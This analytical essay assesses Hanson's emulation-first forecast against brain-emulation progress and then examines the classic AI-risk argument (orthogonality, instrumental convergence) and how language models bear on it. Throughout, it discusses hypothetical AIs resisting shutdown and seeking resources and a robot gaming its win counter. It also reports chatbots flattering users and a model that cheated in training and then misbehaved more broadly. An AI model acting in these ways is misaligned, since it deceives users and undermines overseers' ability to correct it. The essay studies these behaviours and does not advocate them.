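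In 2026 Hanson gave Info-Tech a forecast that people can check much sooner than his date of 2150. He expected spending on software to triple, apparently over about ten years, with 20% of it going to AI companies. That would be about half of their revenue, so in total they would earn about 1.2 times as much as the whole software industry does now. He thought this would affect the economy at least as much as the internet did, but would only keep the economy doubling every twenty years, as it has for over a century. If AI companies earn most of their money outside software and the economy grows much faster than that, his main reason for expecting language models to stall will have proved wrong, whether or not anyone has emulated a brain.

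## Has brain emulation research kept the emulation-first forecast alive?

Hanson's forecast depends partly on how soon people can copy a brain, and neuroscientists have made real progress toward that since he published *The Age of Em*. They have mapped every neuron in an adult fly's brain. One optimistic but well-informed estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Emulation is therefore still plausible this century, but it would come first only if every other kind of AI stayed below human level for about another twenty years, and probably much longer.

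### What an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after an Oxford workshop that Hanson attended, sets out the requirements for emulating a brain. Builders need a scan that shows how the brain's neurons connect and what kind of cell each one is. They have to turn the scan into a working model, with rules for when each cell fires and how its connections change, and they need a computer that can run the model at a useful speed. They don't need a theory of thought, but they must understand neurons well enough to decide which details matter.

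Nobody knew how much detail a brain emulation would need. Most people at the workshop guessed that it would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. They thought this would require microscopes to image the whole brain at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Sandberg and Bostrom then worked out when a computer costing $1 million could run a human brain at each level of detail. The earlier dates below assume that hardware follows the past trend for supercomputers, and the later ones assume the slower trend for ordinary computers.

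| What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of simplified neurons | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

A project with $1 billion to spend could start 11 to 19 years sooner. They concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the brain at the electrical level was enough.

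These dates are for when computers would be powerful enough, not for when anyone would have a scan or a model worth running. The roadmap also mentioned AI as a technology that might overtake emulation, and it didn't predict that emulation would come first. It said that the distance to emulation could at least be measured, while nobody had a clear way to tell how far off AI was. Hanson could cite the roadmap for his view that emulation is possible, but it gave him little support for the claim that emulation would arrive before AI.

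### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain's wiring, researchers photograph thin slices of it under electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes, a job known as proofreading. Researchers published the first complete map, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The next big step was a 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the proofreading for the first version of the fly map at 33 person-years.

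Two larger maps followed in 2026, both covering a fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first in June, with about 160,000 neurons. Another group published the second, of a male fly, on 3 September. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, it covers more than 166,000 neurons and is apparently the largest complete map so far.

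Nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain. The MICrONS project recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the proofreading of that map as unfinished. A cubic millimetre is about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one.

Schons, a physician who led a year-long review of the field, says that maps of small animals now cost about $100 per neuron. Simple multiplication from the largest finished map shows how far there is to go:

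| Nervous system | Neurons | Times the male fly map | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fly, with nerve cord | 166,000 | 1 | $17 million |
| Mouse brain | 70 million | 420 | $7 billion |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 520,000 | $8.6 trillion |

The table makes larger brains look easier to map than they are, because mammals' neurons are bigger and have more branches. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron. The first worm map cost around $16,500 per neuron, and the cost has fallen by a factor of 165 in roughly forty years, to about $100. Falling by another factor of 10,000 would take about seventy years at the same pace.

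There are good reasons to expect a faster pace. Google has released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Researchers can also use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can see the connections, and they can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins to make it easier to follow. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. By his simple extrapolation, the first human map would cost about $100 billion.

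Even the higher mouse estimate is a huge improvement in three years. But that estimate depends on proofreading soon becoming almost fully automatic. Many experts expect this, but nobody has shown it for a whole mammal brain.

### Turning a map into a working brain

A wiring map leaves out much of what a brain does. Mineault, a neuroscientist, explains that it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength of each connection, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers can try to fill these gaps by recording living neurons and adjusting a model of the brain until its activity matches the recordings. However, they have never recorded every neuron in an adult animal at the same time. The most complete recording so far covers about half the neurons of a worm for a few minutes while it was held still.

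The worm is a difficult case for optimists about brain emulation. Its wiring has been public for forty years, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation. Models can now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has a validated emulation of the whole animal. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists and swings its head so quickly, and that it may be harder to record than animals with many more neurons. That is a fair explanation for the missing data, but it also suggests that each new species will bring its own problems.

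Researchers have got further with the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the fly map the same electrical properties and set the strength of all the connections with one adjustable number. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding, much as in a real fly. The result is impressive for such a crude model, but most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model could not learn, fly or court a mate.

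On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that "we've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, and a video showed the body behaving somewhat like a fly. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Andregg claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) notes that Hanson advises the company.

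Independent experts mostly rejected the claim. The critique *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked how a model with no nerve cord controlled a body. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the June map, said he would have expected such a large claim to come with a detailed account of the method. Even Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and called for agreed standards of success.

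Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could control a simulated fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. A worm has no legs, so the network's ability to move the fly's legs must have come from training rather than from the wiring. Realistic movement in a video is therefore poor evidence that a brain has been emulated.

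The September map includes the nerve cord, which removes one of the objections to Eon's demonstration. Hobbyists soon made virtual flies that played video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, admitted that the fly had learned only one track and barely used its vision.

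Learning may be the hardest part to copy. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. A human emulation built this way might act normally for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. To do better, researchers would have to know how connections change over hours and days, which they can't observe because microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue. This matters for Hanson's forecast because he expects ems to do nearly any job a person can, and few jobs can be done without remembering the previous day.

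### Running the model

Computing power has turned out to be less of an obstacle than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. In 2008 they thought computing power and money for scanning facilities were the two things most likely to hold back large emulations. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit. They think the main hardware problem in emulating mammal brains is holding the model in memory and moving data between chips, rather than calculation speed.

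In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron only 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, so the result was far from an emulation. It did show that the human brain is no longer too large for computers to simulate.

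Running costs could still be a problem for an economy of ems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the Nvidia chips that AI companies used in 2023, which would cost about $40,000 an hour in a typical case. The emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. In Hanson's book, most ems run at a thousand times human speed for very low wages.

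A language model helped write the memo and produced most of its appendices, so these figures are only rough. They also describe the first emulations on current hardware. Hanson could reasonably expect chips to become a hundred times cheaper, but cheaper chips would also benefit AI.

### What this does to the forecast

Schons thinks researchers could have an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years. If that works, he optimistically thinks a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years and the costs could be ten times higher. His budget assumes further savings, since he extrapolates that a human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation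 a few decades away.

On these estimates, emulation is roughly on the schedule its supporters predicted. The roadmap's forecast was before mid-century, and Hanson's, in 2016, was within about a century. But emulation now has a strong competitor in AI that people can already buy and use. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

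The late-2040s date is for a generic human emulation, not an em in Hanson's sense. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first emulation would lack any particular person's memories. It would have to learn the many small, unwritten skills that Hanson expects a copied worker to already have, which would take time and require the kind of learning that current models leave out.

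Brain emulation research has kept Hanson's scenario possible but has done little to support his claim that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AGI. That claim now depends almost entirely on language models stalling and no other approach replacing them.

### Weaker positions

Someone who no longer expects emulation to come before AI can still expect it to come soon after, with AI's help. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes this view. Its author thinks a superintelligent AI could do the proofreading and design the experiments, but would still have to wait for neurons to grow, test the method on mice, and scan a human brain. Those steps might take six months if everything worked the first time, but would more likely take over a year. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up all of the physical steps.

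This position gives up the emulation-first forecast completely. It is compatible with Hanson's other claim, that ems will transform the economy even if they arrive second, but the memo rejects that too. It predicts that purpose-built AI will do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than an em, because the brain didn't evolve to run efficiently on a computer.

Others have hoped that emulation would be a safer route and therefore worth speeding up. They reason that a copy of a decent person would start out with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to give them to a machine. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the reasons people work on emulation. It was Schons's main reason at first, but he is less sure of it now because AI is moving so quickly.

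People can hold this preference without believing that emulation is ahead, but they do need it to arrive in time to matter. According to the memo, that could happen only if governments stopped other AI development for long enough, and spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by an estimated total of about nine days. The memo also gives reason to doubt that an emulation would be trustworthy. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone who was drunk or mentally ill.

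Sandberg and Bostrom had counted brain-inspired AI among the benefits of partial progress on emulation. Bostrom later worried about that kind of AI, and his concern would make emulation research look less safe. The memo suggests that the concern matters little at present levels of spending, since it estimates that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

The loosest position is that language models are already ems of a sort, because they learn from what people have written. Ozyrus (2023), in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, used "em" for language models that carry out tasks on their own, and imagined a company replacing its marketing department with a fleet of them. Ozyrus acknowledged that Hanson had brain scans in mind and hadn't anticipated such models.

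Sandberg's work gives a reason to resist this comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues use the 2008 roadmap's definition, in which a simulation only matches what a brain does, while an emulation does it through the same internal causes. They imagine asking a language model trained on someone's diary about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention. The model would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would recall the event or find that it couldn't. Citing a 2012 paper by Sandberg, they argue that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has far more text, but it still isn't a copy of any one of them.

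The argument settles whether a language model is an emulation, but it has less force against someone who only wants to borrow Hanson's economics. His prediction that competition would push wages down towards the cost of running a worker depends on how cheaply people can copy that worker, and hardly at all on where its skills came from. Language models may even fit that part of the book better than real emulations would if they cost $8,000 an hour. But the book's claims about what ems would want and how they would treat one another depend on ems having human memories and motives, so they don't apply to a model just because it can write like a person.

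Sandberg seems to have stayed with the research programme and not taken up the looser comparison. His endorsement of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls it "the most useful quantitative update" he has seen on the roadmap. He praised its data but didn't say that emulations would arrive before other human-level AI. That prediction wasn't in the roadmap either, so he has much less to retract than Hanson does.

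## Was the case for AI risk ever meant to depend on the route?

Hanson's forecast fails if any other kind of AI reaches human level before emulations do, but the case for AI risk requires only that some route lead to capable AI. Well before language models appeared, Omohundro and Bostrom wrote that capable machines of very different designs would have similar reasons to behave dangerously. Neither wrote that every route was equally dangerous, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted people to build AI in some ways and not others, which would have made little sense if they had expected the same outcome from each.

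### The argument in five premises

No early writer set out the central argument in exactly this form, but it is easiest to examine as five premises:

1. People can build machines much more capable than themselves.
2. A machine's capability does not settle what it aims at.
3. Most aims would give a capable machine reason to gain resources and to stop people from changing it.
4. The method people use to build the machine will not reliably give it the aims they intended.
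5. People will not be able to correct the mistake in time.

Someone who accepts all five should expect a machine with aims nobody wanted it to have, good reasons to obstruct people and enough ability to succeed. Other reconstructions divide the argument differently. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* uses at least seven premises. The sixth and seventh connect Bostrom's reasoning to what people should do about it. Its author allows that Bostrom might prefer to word them differently.

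In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be, a final goal being something the agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to get things done, so a brilliant machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island. He thought the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

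The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom added in a note that it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice. The thesis is a good answer to people who expect a sufficiently clever machine to become kind by itself, but it gives no reason to expect that the machine would be unkind.

Bostrom called the claim about resources and resistance the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate more if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more computers. Nearly any other goal would give it the same five intermediate aims, and it could have them without fearing death or enjoying power.

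He claimed that many intelligent agents would pursue these aims across a wide range of goals and situations, but not that all would. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent's equally powerful rivals may already have taken everything worth having. But he thought that modest goals offered less protection than they seem to. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check that it really had made 32. Each check would make it slightly surer, so it might never stop unless checking had some downside or it had something better to do.

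### What the early writers claimed in advance

Omohundro was the most explicit that the method of building AI didn't matter. Omohundro (2008) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said he did not care whether people built a system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would act on all of them. He gave this talk twelve years before GPT-3, so he did not extend the argument to neural networks only after they had succeeded.

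Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very smart people kept arguing against it.

Omohundro's full argument has more steps than the chess example suggests, and some of them are easier to doubt. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Other agents can also offer it bets that it will accept and is certain to lose. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as though it were maximising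 the expected value of some numerical score, called a utility function.

Omohundro concluded that a system able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies, write its goals down as a utility function, and then protect that function from change. He allowed a few exceptions. One, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, so that they would be afraid to harm it.

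Omohundro expected systems of different designs to "converge on a particular architecture" as they learned and improved themselves, so he didn't think design was irrelevant at every stage. This looks a lot like seed AI with a wider choice of starting designs. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training has not been through such a process.

The theorem also doesn't show that any system will turn its goals into a formula. People have inconsistent preferences and buy warranties they don't need, but few lose all their money to someone repeating the same trick. A machine about as hard to fool would gain little from turning its goals into a formula. If it did not fully understand those goals, it might also permanently lose part of what it cared about.

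Bostrom's version requires only an agent that has goals for the future and can work out what would help achieve them. The agent does not have to rewrite itself. He stated both theses without mentioning how the machine would be built. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares later repeated Omohundro's claim about systems of any design. They found the existing arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to model them mathematically.

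Some critics have taken Omohundro to be claiming more than he did. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, describes his paper as being about existing kinds of AI. He had restricted his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, but he invited the misunderstanding in his talk by adding that these included all the systems discussed at the conference.

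Bostrom makes a different kind of route-independence claim in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises his argument as saying that the existence of several routes makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence somehow. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of his five routes had an independent 30% chance of succeeding this century, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

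That figure is too high. Of the five routes, Bostrom saw only AI and emulation as serious candidates for more than a weak form of superintelligence, and the same calculation for those two gives 51%. The routes also aren't independent. A long war or an economic collapse could block all of them at once, while progress on one could help another, as Bostrom expected partial emulations to help AI. His general point still holds, and language models illustrate it, since he did not have to foresee them to be right that some path would make rapid progress.

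However, the argument is only about whether superintelligence will arrive. In the same chapter, Bostrom wrote that the path could make a big difference to the outcome, because it might affect how much control people had over the machines. He gave a reason in his article for The Conversation. He said he would like the developers of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent, but nobody can do that for a system they don't understand.

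A few people asked whether the argument would carry over to neural networks before language models were a concern. Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) describes that paradigm as one of highly strategic agents that try to maximise programmed goals, and asks whether recent advances in machine learning require any changes to it. The post warns that it is uninformed speculation. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, also written before ChatGPT, contrasts the theory that the brain is a general learning system with the theory that it is a collection of specialised parts that evolved separately. According to the essay, people who hold these different theories should expect different routes to AGI and therefore different safety problems.

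Other claims that the case for AI risk does not depend on the route to AGI are more recent. In 2023 Yudkowsky told Bankless that mistakes about a technology as difficult as AI usually make things go worse, and in 2025 he and Soares wrote that their core argument did not depend on whether anyone could understand intelligence. Yudkowsky had already warned in 2008 that neural networks could lead to disaster, but at the time he treated the failure to instil the right aims as a problem with some methods, which a better method such as Friendly AI might avoid.

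His claim that training on human text doesn't make alignment any easier is newer still, because in 2008 he wasn't discussing systems trained that way. He may be right, but he needs separate evidence, since Omohundro's remark about systems "of any design" doesn't support this claim.

### Three systems compared

Comparing systems as different as an emulated human, a hand-designed optimiser and a trained language model shows how much of the argument is independent of the route. A hand-designed optimiser is a program whose makers write down a goal and a procedure for finding actions that achieve it.

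| Premise | Emulated human | Hand-designed optimiser | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build more capable machines | Yes, if emulation works and computers can run it fast | Yes in theory, but in practice only for narrow tasks so far | Already ahead of most people at many tasks; the full range is disputed |
| Capability doesn't settle aims | True in principle, but the copy starts with a person's motives | Fits best, since programmers can write in almost any goal | True in principle, though abilities and habits come from the same training |
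| Most aims favour gaining resources and resisting change | Mixed: most people want to live, but many don't seek power | Fits if the program can reason about the world outside its task | Depends on whether the model has lasting aims |
| The method won't reliably produce the intended aims | Errors in the copy, or a bad choice of person | The written goal leaves something out | Training may produce good behaviour without the aims people wanted |
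| People can't correct mistakes in time | Probably some warning before it works | Little warning if one missing idea makes it work | Weaker models come first, but it is hard to tell whether a correction worked |

The hand-designed optimiser fits the argument most neatly, and the standard theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every program that might be producing what it observes, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. AIXI works with almost any reward, so it is a convenient example for the orthogonality thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong used it to defend a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, though he also argued that physically possible agents could have essentially arbitrary goals. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that AIXI would, as best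 anyone could tell, destroy the world.

Emulation fits the orthogonality thesis less well in practice, though it doesn't refute it. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom listed inheritance as one way to predict a superintelligence's goals, because a good copy of a human might keep that person's motives even after being made more intelligent. He warned that copying or later changes could corrupt those motives. But if inheritance works at all, an emulation would get both its capability and its goals from the person scanned, so knowing who that was would help a good deal in predicting its goals.

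Bostrom's paper also implicitly assumes a particular method of building superintelligence. He wrote that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. This is very plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, because a few lines of code can define pi and nobody knows how to define welfare. The reverse is true for a brain emulation, because the copy would already care about other people roughly as much as the original person did. Making it care only about pi would require extraordinarily difficult changes to the emulated brain.

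It is less obvious that the argument holds for language models, because their developers don't write the goal down and the training text is full of things people care about. But a model can learn about human values without sharing them.

Emulations are also an awkward case for instrumental convergence. Bostrom pointed out that survival is usually one of people's final goals, so an emulation might resist shutdown more readily than a chess robot. He also noted that most people try to acquire far more than they need to live on. But people turn down promotions, give money away and retire early, and some avoid learning things that would help them. This would be hard to explain if human-level intelligence were enough to produce a strong drive for power.

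Defenders can reasonably reply that people are not intelligent enough, or that their goals are too numerous and too easily satisfied. These replies also mean that the thesis describes some minds much better than others, and that a method that produces minds with many limited goals could be safer than one that produces minds with a single unlimited goal.

The instrumental convergence argument applies to a program, even a hand-designed one, only if the program has enough information about its situation. Deep Blue considered only chess moves, so it could not plan to disable its off switch. Omohundro's robot is more dangerous because it can predict how its actions will affect the world, including the people who might unplug it. A language model has a great deal of information about the world, but it has little reason to stay switched on if it answers one question and stops. It would have more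 reason to protect itself if a company gave it a project lasting several months and it had the goal of finishing.

The three systems differ most in how they could end up with the wrong aims. Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal counter of the games it has won. If its programmers tell it to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the counter without ever playing. He thought they could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. The mistake is in how they wrote the goal, so careful programmers could hope to find it by reading their code.

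Nobody writes down an emulation's goal, so its makers would instead risk choosing the wrong person to scan or copying the right person badly. Bostrom said in The Conversation that a crude emulation, with a distorted and only somewhat human mind, would probably come before a faithful one. Language model developers also face the problem that they reward behaviour, and several sets of aims could lead to the same good behaviour during training.

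Bostrom's 2012 paper doesn't fit language models very well. It described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. Observers could rely on its designers having successfully given it a particular goal, infer its motives from those of the person whose brain it was copied from, or work out which intermediate aims would help with almost any goal. A language model isn't copied from one person's brain, and its designers can't simply insert a goal. That leaves mainly the third method, instrumental convergence, which can't be used to predict the model's final goals.

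The route also affects whether people could correct a mistake in time, at least until the machine is far more capable than they are. After that point, Bostrom was pessimistic about every route. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he said that a superintelligent agent would foresee an attempt to switch it off and guard against it. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if each of us had an off switch at the back of the neck.

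The amount of warning people get does depend on the route. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected brain emulation to give clearer warnings than AI, since researchers would probably emulate small animals first. He thought a seed AI might fail almost completely until its builders added the last missing component, and then start improving itself. Language models have developed much more visibly, in a long series of products. That gives people more chances to notice problems, though they may not understand them well enough to fix them. A company that fears its rivals also may not stop to fix a fault it has found, whatever kind of system it is building.

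So the first three premises don't mention a method, but the last two can't be assessed without one. A writer could make a rough estimate of the danger by multiplying, for each route, the chance that it comes first by the chance that the aims go wrong and the chance that nobody corrects them in time, then adding the results. If the writer was certain that seed AI would come first and put the other two chances at 90% each, the danger would be 81%. If trained networks came first instead, and the writer put those two chances at 60% and 50%, it would be 30%.

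These figures are invented, and someone could equally choose numbers that make trained networks look worse. In this example, the wrong forecast makes the original estimate wrong too, but there is still a case for worrying because 30% is an appalling risk. The strength of that case would also be independent of the route only if the last two chances multiplied to about the same number on every route. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom argues in his paper that they do.

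### An argument that fits every route

Omohundro and Bostrom could have applied the same argument if emulations had come first, or if somebody had written a seed AI on a home computer. A critic can fairly complain that an argument that fits every route predicts very little about any of them. Nobody could have inferred from it that the leading systems would learn from human text, that they would be good at conversation before they were good at running a business, or that millions of people would use them. Bostrom accepted some of this in 2012, when he wrote that we can predict the pursuit of the convergent aims, "not the specific actions" an agent would take.

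The argument is also hard to test. Omohundro wrote about "sufficiently advanced" systems, and Bostrom about agents with a "sufficient level of intelligence", but neither said how much was sufficient. A defender can always say that a harmless system has not reached the threshold yet. If the system seems past the threshold and is still harmless, the defender can say that its makers must have counteracted its drives.

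This complaint is overstated if it means that the argument predicts nothing. Bostrom wrote that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it reach its goals. Other things being equal, then, systems that plan better over longer periods should show more signs of protecting themselves and gathering resources, unless their developers train this out of them. Researchers can look for that trend long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Finding no such trend among systems that weren't trained against this behaviour would seriously weaken the argument.

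Defenders also argue, more generally, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A parent can predict that a toddler eating spaghetti will stain a white shirt without knowing which mouthful will spill. Similarly, early writers who were wrong about seed AI could still be right that superintelligence would be dangerous.

People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the route to it, but such a forecast is more reliable when they have seen similar cases before and nearly every route leads to the same result. Writers on AI risk have neither advantage. Nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, and the method of building an AI might change how it turns out. The argument that the route doesn't matter is therefore strongest for Bostrom's claim that people will reach superintelligence by one path or another, since only one path has to succeed. It is weaker for the claim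 that the result will be a disaster, since this requires most of the likely paths to end badly.

In a 2014 interview, Bostrom said that most of the final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. His paperclip maximiser, for example, might kill people to stop them from switching it off. If safe goals are rare, a builder who isn't very precise in setting an agent's goal will probably give it an unsafe one.

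Even if most possible goals would end badly, no method of building an AI picks a goal at random. Programmers write down goals that seem useful to them, a brain scan copies an existing person's motives, and training favours whatever earns approval in its examples. Each method makes some goals far more likely than others, and the likely ones could be better or worse than a random choice. To show that nearly every route ends badly, Bostrom would have had to consider what each method tends to produce. He could not have done this for large language models in 2014, because nobody had yet invented the network design behind them.

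## Which parts of the case change when the system is trained on human text?

Several critics have since asked what aims a language model's training tends to produce. They argue that this route is less dangerous than the ones the early writers had in mind, because a language model learns human concepts before anyone gives it a task, it usually does what a request means even when the wording is careless, and people can study each version before they build the next. The critics mostly dispute the last two of the five premises behind the case for risk, which concern producing the intended aims and correcting mistakes in time.

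The critics are largely right that it has become easier to tell a machine what people want. It is much less clear that a system smarter than people would act on what it was told, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt that it would.

### Why human text might make a difference

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, raised a general version of the objection in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thought the classic arguments treated abilities and goals as arriving separately, so that someone would build a powerful planner and then have to find a safe goal for it. In machine learning, one training process shapes both. For example, a robot that keeps breaking vases is bad at cleaning houses, so a company has to improve the robot's goals before anyone will buy it. For the same reason, he gave little weight to the fact that a large share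 of possible goals would be dangerous.

This applies to any trained system, even one not trained on text. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Asterisk, Collier added an argument that depends on human text. The most capable systems learn from writing that carries human values and ways of thinking, and when they have harmed people, the motives have been easy to recognise. For instance, chatbots have flattered some users into dependence because flattery keeps people coming back and makes money.

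That explains why a company might end up rewarding flattery, but not what the model itself is aiming at. Collier's other example is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, as a case of AI growing into an alien shape. Collier replied that jealousy is hardly alien. She added that developers have since handled this problem reasonably well, because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare.

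Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between the two camps in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the theoretical case for power-seeking assumed a system that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. In his view, language models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from text, and later training mostly selects from these.

Amodei did not find this entirely reassuring. Human text includes many stories in which AIs rebel, and a model might imitate those AIs or take some moral idea to a terrible extreme. He described an experiment in which Anthropic told a model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. The model cheated, apparently came to see itself as a bad character, and began misbehaving in unrelated ways. When the researchers told it that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it did not go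 on to misbehave in other ways.

If Amodei is right, training on human text gives people less reason to fear a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because of a badly written goal, and more reason to fear one that develops a bad character. His company sells these models, so he has an interest in believing that careful training can make them safe. But his experiment is evidence against that belief, because few people would have guessed that permission to cheat would make a model behave better.

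### Barnett's argument about specifying values

The best-known dispute about what the early writers got wrong here began with Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett noted that people can fail to do what you wanted because your instructions left something out, or because they don't care about following them. He argued that MIRI's writers used to think both problems would be hard for AI, and that language models had made it much easier to say what we want.

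MIRI called this the value specification problem. A planner tries to maximize a score, called its utility function *U*. If *U* leaves out something people care about, the planner will sacrifice that thing whenever doing so raises the score even slightly. Solving the problem requires a *U* that agrees closely with human judgement and that people can put into a machine.

Barnett distinguished this from whether an AI understands human values, since an AI could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer. But GPT-4 gave reasonable answers when people asked it whether something was right or wrong, and it generally followed the intention behind a request. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model and use its verdict as a good enough *U*, meaning one about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. He said this would not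 make an AI care about the verdict.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that he had never since 1996 thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI was always talking about preferences. Human values are complicated, which makes them harder to instil correctly. He compared an AI that predicts human judgements well to an improved ball bearing for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need good bearings, but the lack of them was never the obstacle to building one.

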